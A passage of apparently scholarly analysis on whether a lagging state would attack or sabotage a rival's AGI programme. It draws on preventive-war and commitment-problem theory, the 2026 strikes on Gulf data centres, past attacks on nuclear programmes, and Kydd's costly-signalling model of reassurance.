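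*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries with no option to attack. Each chooses whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. One country gets there first, and the other receives a smaller benefit as the technology spreads. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of haste, both tend to accelerate, even if they would be better off slowing down together. If the risks seem larger, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

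A promise to share raises *B*, and so reduces what a country loses by coming second, only if that country believes it. Between two nuclear powers, a distrusted promise is therefore more likely to lead to a race than to a war. A race is still a bad outcome if haste makes an accident or a loss of control more likely.

Espionage could be an even easier alternative to an attack. Delaney points out that a laggard may never fall far enough behind to need an attack if it can steal the leader's models well into an intelligence explosion. China is short of computing power, though, so it might be unable to make full use of what it stole. If American companies made their models impossible to steal, they would protect the lead but also remove one of China's alternatives to sabotage. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might want to stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals could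 see more. People who favour an American lead would want the highest level.

Finally, the laggard could accept the offer and hope the leader treats it well. This makes more sense if the leader would gain little by crushing it. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let the leader win, from an overwhelming one, which would let it win with almost no harm to itself. A leader with only a decisive advantage might prefer trade and growth to a confrontation, especially if a few nuclear weapons could still reach its cities. So *s* might be somewhat above zero even without a promise.

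Mueller suggests that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, though such rewards are also the easiest for the leader to cut off.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

In March 2026, after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The strikes were not motivated by a race to AGI, but The Intercept (2026) described them as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. According to Murphy, in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, the drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March. A third site, in Bahrain, was damaged, though it is less clear that Iran meant to hit it.

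Attacks and threats continued on both sides. Georgia Tech reports that on 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a Tehran data centre belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. At the end of March, Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as targets. The Financial Times then reported another strike on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, and Iranian media claimed a strike on an Oracle site in Dubai. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had also threatened the Stargate AI data centre in the Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

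These events make it harder to argue that states would regard data centres as off limits. They also show that a much weaker state can damage some data centres with fairly cheap weapons. But Iran was already at war, it struck sites in neighbouring countries rather than in the United States, and it was retaliating rather than trying to stop a power shift. A Chinese attack on American soil in peacetime would be far more likely to escalate.

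A war over Taiwan would be a closer parallel. Mueller notes that in such a war either country might attack the other's AI industry to gain leverage or weaken its military, even if AI had nothing to do with the cause. Much of *c* represents the losses from starting a war, which a laggard that is already fighting one has already incurred. An attack on the leading AI program that made no sense in peacetime could then become rational, without any change in how much either side believed the promise to share.

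## How often shifting power has led to war

No state has yet attacked a rival's AI programme to stop it from becoming dominant, so the evidence on how often declining states fight comes from older rivalries. Political scientists disagree about what that evidence shows, partly because some count wars and others count power shifts.

### Counting wars and counting shifts

*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) examined the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997. Lindley's best estimate was that 29% of them, or about 23 wars, were preventive or preemptive, though the figure ranged from 19% to 33% depending on how the wars were classified. The share after 1945 was about twice as high as in the nineteenth century.

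Lindley's databases did not record how soon the attackers expected to be attacked, so he could not separate preventive wars from preemptive ones. He relied on codings of which states were satisfied with the status quo and which wanted to change it, and counted a war as preventive or preemptive if a satisfied state attacked a dissatisfied one. This test is loose because a satisfied state may attack for reasons unrelated to a power shift, and a declining state may itself be dissatisfied.

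In his 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, Dan Reiter found that only three of 67 wars between 1816 and 1980 were preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. This is weaker evidence against a link between shifting power and war than it seems, because preemptive wars are started by states that expect to be attacked soon. It tells us very little about states that attack because they fear being weaker in ten years' time.

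Both counts also leave out power shifts that ended peacefully. Even if every war had been preventive, shifting power might still lead to war only once in a hundred times. To estimate that risk, a researcher has to compare pairs of states that fought and pairs that did not.

Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, measured how often the preventive motive was present when wars began and estimated its effect on the probability of war. He did this for two types of pairs of states, one of them pairs of major powers. The motive was often present, but it had no consistent effect. Both findings can be true because the motive may be just as common in years of peace.

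Researchers can't directly observe how leaders expect power to shift. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) addresses this with a statistical model that forecasts each state's future power, which is then used to estimate its future chance of winning a war against each rival. When that estimated chance rose, the rival became more likely to start a war.

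This is closer to a test of Fearon's model, and better evidence than Lemke's that expected shifts raise the risk of war. But war between any two states in any one year is so rare that even a doubled risk would usually be small. A statistical forecast may also differ from what leaders believed at the time. In the late 1940s, for example, American intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely year for the Soviet Union to get the bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949.

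Both results could be right if only large, fast shifts are dangerous. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 power shifts, of which 100 are large and fast. If 20 of those 100 lead to war, and 9 of the other 900 do, the overall rate is 2.9%. A researcher looking at all the shifts together would conclude that they hardly matter, even though the large, fast ones carry a 20% risk.

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts as "exceedingly rare". If this is right, most shifts in the historical record are ones that Fearon's model predicts would pass peacefully. The record therefore offers little evidence about an intelligence explosion, which would shift power much faster than almost any case in the data.

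Some evidence also supports Powell's suggestion that access to credit could help a rising state compensate its rival. In an example from Krainin, Ramsay and Wang's *War with Sovereign Debt*, a rising state's future gains are worth about nine years of the disputed income, but without a loan it could hand over only one year's. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) extended Lemke's study of major powers, covering 1816 to 1992, and found that wars were more likely when interest on government debt was higher.

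That article also concludes that unlikely but extreme shifts are the most dangerous. If the shift never happens, the borrower may be unable to repay, so lenders are reluctant to advance enough money to prevent a war. A bid for decisive strategic advantage through AI could be such a shift.

### Who attacks whom

A laggard that attacked the leading AI power would probably be the weaker side. In Lindley's data, states that started preventive or preemptive wars had on average less than half the power of the states they attacked, while states that started wars to overturn the status quo were usually at least twice as strong as their victims. Lindley thinks this suggests the preventive and preemptive attackers were desperate.

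Schub (2017), in *Unfair Fights*, found almost the opposite among rivals pursuing nuclear weapons. Conflict was most likely when a much stronger state faced one that was weak in conventional forces but rising. Rising states about to draw level with a rival, which many theories treat as the most dangerous case, were not especially likely to be involved in a conflict.

The studies measure different things, and Schub's is more relevant because it starts from an identifiable power shift instead of inferring a motive from which states were satisfied. A strong state can attack a weak one with few losses and a good chance of success. This fits Burdette and Demelash's judgement that a state with a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent such a monopoly. But China is not weak in conventional forces and already has nuclear weapons, so neither an American nor a Chinese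 attack would closely resemble the most dangerous cases in Schub's data.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the closest historical parallel to a race for AGI, because a state that completes one gains a great deal of power at a fairly identifiable moment. Levy argues in *Preventive War* that limited power shifts are most likely to provoke an attack if they cross an important military threshold, and his clearest example is the nuclear threshold. Sobek, Foster and Robison found that nuclear weapons programmes make armed conflict more likely, especially as a state gets closer to the bomb.

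Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, assembled the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Every target had a nuclear programme, so they examined why only some programmes provoked attacks. One factor was a history of violent conflict between the two states. Its coefficient, which measures how strongly it was associated with the outcome, was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The data are compatible with any value from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the association is clearly positive but its size is uncertain. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures, which confirms the calculation but not the historical judgements behind the data.

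Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, which had fought against it in 1948 and 1973, but never attacked Algeria's nuclear plants. Algeria was hardly friendly and may also have wanted a bomb, but it had not fought a major war with Israel. So the expected increase in a rival's power was not enough by itself to provoke an attack. Israel also cared how the rival would use that power, which is what a promise to share is meant to settle.

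The evidence is mixed on whether fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks. In a 2009 version of their paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that it did not seem to, and that attackers would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. But Fuhrmann's later survey includes several cases in which the consequences did matter. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Fear of condemnation was one reason India never attacked. In 2007, Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor in Syria. He thought the mission would be easy but refused because an unannounced attack would cause "severe blowback".

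Perhaps governments rarely seriously consider an attack that would obviously be ruinous. If so, datasets mostly contain cases where the likely losses were bearable, which makes the effect of those losses hard to detect statistically.

Most of the attacks on nuclear facilities took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. This supports the concern that a war over Taiwan would put AI data centres at far greater risk than a peacetime race would.

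Counts of air raids also miss much of the violence. *Turning a Blind Eye* (Horschig 2024) presents a newer dataset of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2023, which includes assassinations, sabotage and cyberattacks. Assassinations were the most common method, followed by air strikes, and attacks became more frequent over time. Other countries usually did no more than condemn the attacks, and they tended to say little if the target kept quiet. A country lagging in AI might therefore expect a weaker reaction to covert attacks on AI researchers or data centres than to open strikes.

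### States that attacked

In 1914 German leaders had reason to fear Russia's growth, because Russia was enlarging its army under a programme due to finish in 1917 and building railways that would help it mobilise faster. That spring Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, urged the foreign minister to bring about a war before Germany's enemies grew too strong, according to the minister's later account.

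Historians still disagree about how much this fear explains. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe, in which case they might have fought even if Russia had not been growing stronger. Others think German leaders meant to support Austria-Hungary in a local war and misjudged how Russia would respond. *Strategies of Prevention* (Walker, 2008) describes a position between these, held by the political scientist Dale Copeland, that a declining state may start a crisis without wanting a war, because a diplomatic victory would slow its decline and a war now would be better than one later. On this view, Germany's hope that Russia would back down is compatible with a preventive motive.

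How each war is classified matters because there have been so few wars between great powers. Reiter counts the First World War as preemptive, while other scholars use it as the leading example of a preventive war.

The war did stop Russia's rise for a time, since Russia had collapsed by early 1918. But Germany lost anyway. According to an essay published by History News Network, Germany's attack persuaded a hesitant Britain that Germany was aggressive and had to be stopped. A laggard that attacked the leading AI power might similarly push undecided countries into the leader's coalition.

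**Israel and Iraq's reactor in 1981.** Israel bombed Osiraq, Iraq's French-built reactor, because it expected Iraq to use it to make nuclear bombs. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have produced several, and spoke of another Holocaust. Iran had already bombed the reactor in 1980, at the start of its war with Iraq, but did only minor damage. According to Fuhrmann, the Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel was well placed to attack because it had only one essential site to destroy and Iraq was not yet close to a bomb.

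The raid destroyed the reactor, and Fuhrmann and Kreps note that France then stopped helping Iraq's nuclear programme. Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb for long is less clear. Iraq went on to develop uranium enrichment, and when the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in 1991, it missed some because it did not know they existed or where they were. An attack can destroy a known programme but leave the attacker less able to track its replacement.

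**Iran in 2025 and 2026.** In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear programme was less likely than press coverage suggested. Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that strikes would work, because Iran had spread its facilities over many sites, possibly including secret ones, and had the expertise to rebuild them fairly quickly.

Some of those conditions had changed by June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iran. Israel and Iran had fired directly at each other twice in 2024, so they now had the history of violence that usually precedes such strikes. Israel had also badly weakened Iran's air defences and Iran's ally Hezbollah, so it could expect fewer losses if it attacked. Israeli leaders said Iran was getting close to a nuclear bomb.

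The 2025 strikes damaged Iran's main enrichment sites, but estimates of how long they set back its nuclear program varied. President Trump said they had obliterated the sites. An early American intelligence assessment suggested a delay of only months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Inspectors also lost track of Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Less than a year later, the United States and Israel bombed Iran again. The 2026 war had other aims too, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the 2025 strikes had removed the threat.

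In the running example, a war settles who controls the good in every later period, but Israel's 1981 raid and the 2025 strikes only delayed the programmes they targeted. A laggard that expected to delay the leader's AI programme by only a year or two would gain much less from attacking than in the model, unless it could use that time to catch up. It might also have to attack repeatedly.

### States that held back

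From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but the government never seriously pursued one, even though war was its best chance to keep the monopoly.

*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the US Defense Department's archives, considers moral aversion to starting wars probably the most important reason. Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* quotes President Truman calling preventive wars "weapons of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States". It also quotes NSC-68, a 1950 strategy paper for Truman, which said the idea would be repugnant to many Americans. But both statements came after the first Soviet nuclear test, when an attack had already become more dangerous.

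The United States also had practical reasons for restraint. It had few bombs in the first years after the war, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American leaders also overestimated how long their monopoly would last. So the case doesn't show how the United States would have behaved if it had been confident of a complete victory with few losses. An AGI monopoly would be more tempting to use if it offered such a victory. Moral aversion to preventive war can also weaken, as the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003 suggests.

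Still, this is the best precedent for a state that could lose a technological monopoly, and it counts against Burdette and Demelash's conclusion.

In the early 1960s the United States faced a similar decision about China. President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would behave more aggressively because of its government and its revolutionary ideology. Fuhrmann reports that his administration considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons or sending saboteurs from Taiwan. American diplomats also approached the Soviet Union about joint action, without success. Officials decided that the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

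Within eight years of China's first nuclear test in 1964, President Nixon was visiting Beijing to improve relations. Kennedy was roughly right about when China would get the bomb but too pessimistic about how it would behave. A lagging power that attacks because it expects the worst from a dominant rival never finds out whether that expectation was wrong.

Neither American decision depended on a promise from the rising state. The United States could tolerate a nuclear-armed Soviet Union or China because it kept a large deterrent of its own. A laggard facing a rival with a decisive strategic advantage would not have that protection.

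### Britain and the United States

The best-known peaceful power shift is the one from Britain to the United States. In 1816 Britain was far stronger, but by 1914 the American economy was more than twice the size of Britain's. Britain gave way in several disputes. It accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border in the 1890s, and in 1901 it agreed that the United States could build and control a canal across Central America alone.

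Walker studied Britain, Russia and the United States as they lost power relative to rivals over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and found that they usually preferred responses other than force. They could negotiate, form alliances, apply pressure or accept the change. Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* also found that power shifts have only sometimes led to war. Counting only the shifts that ended in fighting would leave out most of these decisions.

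The American rise was easier for Britain to accept because it took decades, which gave Britain time to adjust, and because Germany was closer and, by 1900, more threatening. Krainin and colleagues suggest that access to credit may also have helped, since democracies can often borrow more easily.

Britain had no enforceable guarantee of how a dominant United States would treat it. The United States treated it well in many ways, but also used its dominant position against Britain when their interests differed. When Britain and France invaded Egypt during the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain was an American ally that depended on the dollar, and American financial pressure forced it to withdraw.

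### Why peaceful shifts are hard to interpret

If few power shifts lead to war, the simplest explanation is that declining states care less about them than Fearon's model assumes. *Why Nations Still Fight* (Lebow 2025) offers some support. In its dataset of significant uses of armed force between states since 1945, many attacking states showed no sign of having tried to assess the balance of power, and nearly three-quarters of the cases involved serious miscalculation.

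But even if the model is right, wars would be rare if most shifts were slow enough for the rising state to compensate its rival, or if the declining state would lose more from war than it could gain. Britain's experience fits the first explanation and the American decision not to attack China fits the second, so neither case contradicts the model.

The threat of attack can also prevent a power shift. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Debs and Monteiro model a state deciding whether to invest in a large and rapid increase in its military power. If its rival can see the investment and would attack to stop it, the state does not invest, and there is no war. War becomes possible when the state might invest secretly, because the rival may then attack on suspicion alone. Sometimes the rival will attack a state that had not invested, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

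A count of preventive attacks can understate their importance because it leaves out the states that the threat of attack deterred. Suppose 100 states would each like to build a powerful new weapon, but the threat that rivals would attack any programme they discovered stops 90 from trying. If the other ten try in secret, and rivals discover and attack three of them, a historian would find only three attacks among the 100 states and might wrongly conclude that preventive attacks hardly matter.

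There are also few relevant cases. Suppose nuclear powers had faced a large, rapid shift in favour of another nuclear power ten times, and none of these shifts had led to an attack. If the true risk of attack were 26% per case, ten peaceful outcomes in a row would still occur about one time in 20. Such a record would rule out the idea that these shifts usually lead to war, but it would not rule out a risk high enough to alarm any government.

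Debs and Monteiro's argument is hard to apply to AI. American companies are openly building enormous data centres, and the prospect of a Chinese attack has not stopped them. If they and the US government have judged the danger correctly, their decision to build is evidence that the risk is low, because a state that expected to be attacked would have held back. But the companies are investing mainly to make money and to beat one another. They may not have considered how their progress looks to Chinese military planners, and a war would harm their country far more than it would harm them.

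## Disputes over commitment-problem explanations of war

Because there are so few relevant cases, the argument about a dominant AI power depends heavily on Fearon's model and its assumptions. The general approach is now standard. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that in widely used textbooks the idea of war as failed bargaining has replaced the older idea that states fight because they want something. But political scientists still dispute much of the approach, including the assumption that a rising state can do nothing about its own rise.

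### Bargaining over power itself

In the basic model, the leader's power grows on its own, and the two states bargain only over the proceeds. But governments can choose whether to build weapons. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, lets the two states also divide the military resources that determine who would win a war. In his model they never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been, because the rising state gives up enough of its future strength that it will have no reason to demand more later. The leader in the running example could do this by holding its chance of winning at 0.56.

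States have sometimes made such bargains. After the First World War, the United States planned a navy "second to none" and had an economy large enough to build a bigger fleet than Britain's. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers agreed to limits on their fleets, which meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The treaty lasted more than a decade, until Japan withdrew. In 1951, France and West Germany went further and put their coal and steel industries, which both would need for a war, under a common High Authority. It could fine violators but not physically stop them. Chadefaux thinks its monitoring was valuable anyway, because a persistent violation would have warned the other side of hostile intentions.

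An AI lead would be harder to give up than a battleship, partly because researchers can't unlearn what they know. Chadefaux accepts that states cannot hand over knowledge or experience, but argues that these bring power only in combination with material resources, which states can give up. Suppose know-how and chips contribute equally to power. A leader with four times the laggard's know-how could then restore the balance by keeping a quarter as many chips as the laggard. The United States has about seven times China's computing power by Epoch AI's estimate, so cutting its share to a quarter of China's would be a very large concession.

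Chadefaux's peaceful result also assumes that military resources have no value in themselves, but chips used to design weapons have many other uses, such as designing medicines. When he drops this assumption, war becomes possible again if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. The declining state demands a large share now to protect its future strength, and the impatient rising state refuses to give up so much. He suggests that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy might be the most dangerous pair, which would describe China facing an American lead. But he warns that a government's patience is hard to observe.

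Other countries complicate the bargain too. If the United States slowed down to reassure China, it would lose some of its lead over Russia. If it gave China chips instead, Taiwan and Japan would have reason to worry. Chadefaux uses a three-state model to show that a rising state may prefer to fight one neighbour if appeasing it would mean losing too much to another.

Even a peaceful bargain over power could end badly for the laggard. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, examined states that divide territory that brings military strength. Suppose each state starts with half, its chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and the other numbers are the same as in the running example. In each period, the state making the demands can take another 1% of the territory, and its rival does just as well by conceding as by fighting. After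 40 periods, the rival has 10% left. By then it would gain nothing from a war, so it gives up the rest.

The weaker state does better if territory has less effect on the fighting. If each additional 1% of territory adds only half a percentage point to the chance of winning, the demands stop at 70% of the territory. Fearon calls this defence dominance. Similarly, a laggard in AI could make concessions and still keep a secure share if each additional advance brings little military advantage, but it could lose everything without a war if each brings a large one. Fearon's states may also fight if a small concession would cause a sudden jump in power. Gaining the ability to disable a rival's nuclear command system might be such a jump.

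### Progress that a rival cannot see

Chadefaux assumes that each state can see what the other has given up. The laggard could probably tell whether the leader had closed a large data centre, but not whether its researchers had found a way to get the same results from half the chips. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to examine both military and commercial secrets to verify a limit. Even a leader willing to slow down might therefore be unable to prove that it had.

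Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that this kind of uncertainty is the main cause of preventive war. They say that most large, rapid power shifts come from investments in weapons, and that the threat of attack deters these investments only if rivals can see them. War becomes more likely as the investments become harder to detect, and as the possible power shift grows relative to the cost of a preventive war.

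Suppose a secret weapons programme would cost a state twenty times as much as a war to stop it. The state gains by attacking if it thinks the chance that the programme exists is above 5%. Suppose its initial estimate is 30%, and it sends inspectors who would find a real programme 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the estimate falls to about 8%. The state still gains by attacking, although more than nine in ten such attacks would hit a state with no programme. A clean report could prevent the war only if inspectors would find at least about 88% of real programmes.

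AI may be easier to spy on than this suggests. Delaney doubts that American companies can keep China from tracking their technical progress, though he thinks an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could still surprise it. He also points out that even with good espionage, China would not learn how a new system would change the balance of power, which is much harder to predict.

Better information doesn't guarantee peace between the United States and China. Openness deters the rising state only if that state believes its rival would attack. If a war would hurt China so much that its threat to attack isn't believable, China could see the United States pulling ahead but be unable to stop it.

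### Iraq in 2003

The American invasion of Iraq is a useful test because Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme at the time, so the power shift that Washington wanted to prevent was not happening. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, a debate with the political scientist David Lake, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue that the war still fits a theory of rational states.

In Debs and Monteiro's account, American leaders feared that a nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein would be impossible to remove, and the Gulf War of 1991 had convinced them that defeating him before he had such weapons would be fairly easy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they had less confidence that their intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, but their findings were ambiguous. North Korea did have a nuclear weapons programme, yet the United States did not invade. Debs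 and Monteiro attribute this to the damage that North Korea could do to American allies with conventional weapons.

Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, agrees that Iraq could not credibly promise to stay disarmed, but he thinks bargaining theory does not explain why the US and Iraqi governments failed to solve this problem. The Bush administration believed that Saddam was uniquely evil, while Saddam was trying to send different messages to several audiences. In Lake's view, both governments also deluded themselves, so their mistakes did not come only from information the other side was hiding.

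The 2013 debate was partly about how sure American officials were that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. Lake wrote that everyone in the administration was convinced it was, so uncertainty could not explain their decision to go to war. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not sure Iraq had a programme but could not rule one out. Their reply is plausible but hard to test against the public record, because the administration was trying to win support for the war and had reason to sound more certain than it was.

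They also disagreed about why Saddam did not do more to prove that he had disarmed. Lake thought he wanted Iran and Iraq's Shia majority to remain unsure. Debs and Monteiro answered that he had been addressing these audiences for more than a decade, so his concern with them could not have been the fundamental cause of a war in 2003. But Iraq had been unable to make binding promises for just as long. The main change was in how much risk American leaders would tolerate after September 11, and Debs and Monteiro acknowledge that their framework cannot explain where such preferences come from.

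Lake's most damaging argument is that the Bush administration planned to remove Saddam but did not realistically consider what it would cost to govern Iraq afterwards, perhaps because an honest estimate would have weakened public support. A commentator in Washington Monthly also raised the issue of cost, asking how Debs and Monteiro could consider a strike on Iran's nuclear facilities too costly but not years of occupying Iraq.

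The political scientist Spaniel argues that imperfect information cannot explain the Iraq War, because Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began. Ahsan Butt offers another explanation, that the United States fought mainly to restore its status after the humiliation of September 11. If he is right, better inspections might not have prevented the invasion.

The commitment problem still helps explain why the United States worried about Iraq and why it attacked Iraq instead of North Korea, but it does much less to explain why American leaders expected the war to be easy. Leaders considering an attack on a rival's AI programme could make a similar mistake if they planned the sabotage carefully but gave little thought to how the rival would respond. A laggard might also provoke such an attack by exaggerating its progress to impress its own citizens or frighten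 Taiwan, much as Saddam wanted Iran to think he might have weapons of mass destruction.

### Who decides and who pays

The model treats each state as a single person who receives all the gains from war and bears all the losses. Fearon set aside wars in which leaders benefit while the population suffers the losses in his 1995 work, although he considered them very important in practice. Lake and Wan describe later research that keeps the bargaining framework but gives leaders, their advisers and the public different incentives.

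This matters for a promise to share because the people it benefits may not be the ones who decide whether to accept it. Suppose China thinks there is an even chance that the United States will become dominant, and fully believes a promise of 0.4 per period for the Chinese people. Waiting is then worth 5.05 to the country, and war is worth 4. But if China's rulers expect a dominant United States to remove them and leave them with nothing, waiting is worth only 3.25 to them, so they would choose war even though the country would do better by waiting. They would be even more tempted if they expected others to bear most of the losses, though they could hardly count on that in a nuclear war.

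An American president would be making promises about technology that private companies own. Delaney thinks it is somewhat accurate to treat China as a single actor, but in the United States independent companies make many of the key decisions about AI. He expects the US government to become more involved if China starts attacking American AI projects. Until then, a president would have to restrain several competing companies to keep a promise to slow down, and buy or compel access to their models to keep a promise to share.

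Companies that want Chinese customers might favour some forms of sharing, but they would have little reason to give models away or help a Chinese competitor. A Chinese official would therefore have to ask whether a future president would want to keep the promise and whether the companies would allow it.

Domestic opposition can also break a bargain over military power. Chadefaux gives the example of Japan's prime minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who was the target of an assassination attempt in 1930 after he signed another naval treaty. Many right-wing politicians and army officers saw the treaty as a betrayal. An American president who scrapped data centres to reassure China might face the same accusation, and a successor could start building again.

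### Whether any evidence could refute the theory

No court can enforce agreements between states, and their relative power is always changing somewhat, so a historian can find a commitment problem before almost any war. Powell recognised the danger that the term was "largely serving as a catch-all label". He responded by looking for a few general mechanisms that explain many wars. This works only if researchers say in advance how large and fast a shift in power must be to cause a war, because afterwards they can always decide that the shift was large enough.

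Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, raised a more general difficulty. If rational states fight because they are uncertain about each other, outside observers will be uncertain too. He compared explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If each of 20 similar crises carried a 10% risk of war, a theory might explain why about two led to war, but not why those two did. Coletta (2003) reports a mistake in Gartzke's proof and finds that correcting it appears to reduce the advantage of using larger samples to address this problem.

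Gartzke's argument applies better to wars that start from suspicion than to Fearon's original model of shifting power, in which both states know everything relevant and fight anyway. Historians studying a war of the second kind still face uncertainty, because they have to work out what leaders privately expected.

In 2000, Jonathan Kirshner questioned whether rational people with the same information must reach the same conclusion about a war. Wars are so complicated that equally well-informed experts may disagree about how one would go. AI is at least as hard to forecast. Fearon and Brundage wrote for the same volume with access to much the same public evidence, but disagreed about whether AI could threaten nuclear deterrence. If American and Chinese leaders disagree in this way, exchanging information may not bring them much closer to a deal.

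Still, some of the theory's predictions can be tested. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a laboratory bargaining game in which there were fewer preventive wars when the power shift was smaller, as the theory predicts. If the size of the shift had made no difference, that would have been evidence against the theory. The result is only modest support because the players had some money at stake, far less than a government risks in a war.

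Historical evidence would also seriously weaken the theory if it showed that declining states were no more likely to attack when they faced a large, fast shift in power and expected war to do them little damage, or if private records showed that leaders who started supposedly preventive wars had hardly thought about the future balance of power. The evidence would be even stronger if a rising state verifiably gave up its coming advantage and was attacked anyway.

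The commitment-problem theory implies that China should become more willing to sabotage American AI projects as it expects a larger American lead, and less willing if it can verify limits on that lead. If its behaviour stayed the same whether it expected to be three months or three years behind, something other than the commitment problem would probably be driving its policy.

### The promise and the prediction of war

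Most of these objections concern whether a laggard would attack, and they give a dominant leader no new reason to share. The United States could break its promise even if Chinese leaders never considered a war, because its incentive to do so comes from no longer needing anything in return. Uncertainty, miscalculation and divided governments make an attack harder to predict and affect whom the leader must reassure. The doubts about testing the theory justify less confidence in any forecast of war.

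Chadefaux's objection weakens the argument more because it offers a way out of the commitment problem, in which the leader gives up some of its future power while the laggard can still check that it has done so. A plan to win first and share afterwards instead postpones the concession until the laggard can no longer insist on it.

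## What costly signals can and cannot show

A leading country that does not want to give up any of its future power might instead try to prove that it would use that power decently. Chinese leaders can observe what the United States does but not what it intends. An act is informative only if a country that meant to exploit its dominance would be less likely to do it than one that didn't. Chinese leaders would learn almost nothing from a speech about sharing, since either kind of country could give one. A costly signal works if the sacrifice it requires would deter a country with bad intentions but not one with good intentions.

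### Kydd's theory and the Soviet cuts of 1988

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance on this idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, a trustworthy state prefers to cooperate as long as the other side does too, while an untrustworthy state would rather exploit the other's cooperation. A state can try to prove it is trustworthy by making a gesture that leaves it somewhat exposed. An untrustworthy state will copy the gesture if it is too small, in order to be trusted with something bigger later. But even a trustworthy state will refuse to make a gesture that is too large, because it would lose too much if the other side turned out to be untrustworthy.

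Kydd applied the theory to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. A Soviet government that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those forces badly, while one that only wanted to defend itself could manage without them.

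Suppose a defensive Soviet government would lose 1 unit by making the withdrawal and an aggressive one would lose 5, and either would gain 3 if the West trusted it. Only the defensive government would withdraw. If Western leaders had thought there was a 30% chance that the government was defensive, seeing it withdraw would make them certain. But if one in five aggressive governments would have withdrawn anyway, perhaps to save money, the leaders could raise their estimate only to 68%.

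Some American officials remained doubtful. Brent Scowcroft, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, suspected in early 1989 that Gorbachev wanted to divide the Western alliance. The Soviet economy was also in trouble, which made the cuts less of a sacrifice. Most of the doubts faded after Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall later that year.

Gorbachev's gesture was convincing because he gave up some of the means of attack. The closest equivalent in AI would be for the United States to give up part of its lead, as in Chadefaux's bargains over power. A leading power that wants to keep its whole lead has to sacrifice something else to make its promise convincing.

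### Costs that both kinds of leader would pay

Patell and Guest examine the alternatives using four kinds of cost from Fearon (1997) and Quek (2021). Whatever the leader does later, it bears sunk costs immediately and installment costs in the future. Tied-hands and reducible costs depend on whether the leader keeps its word.

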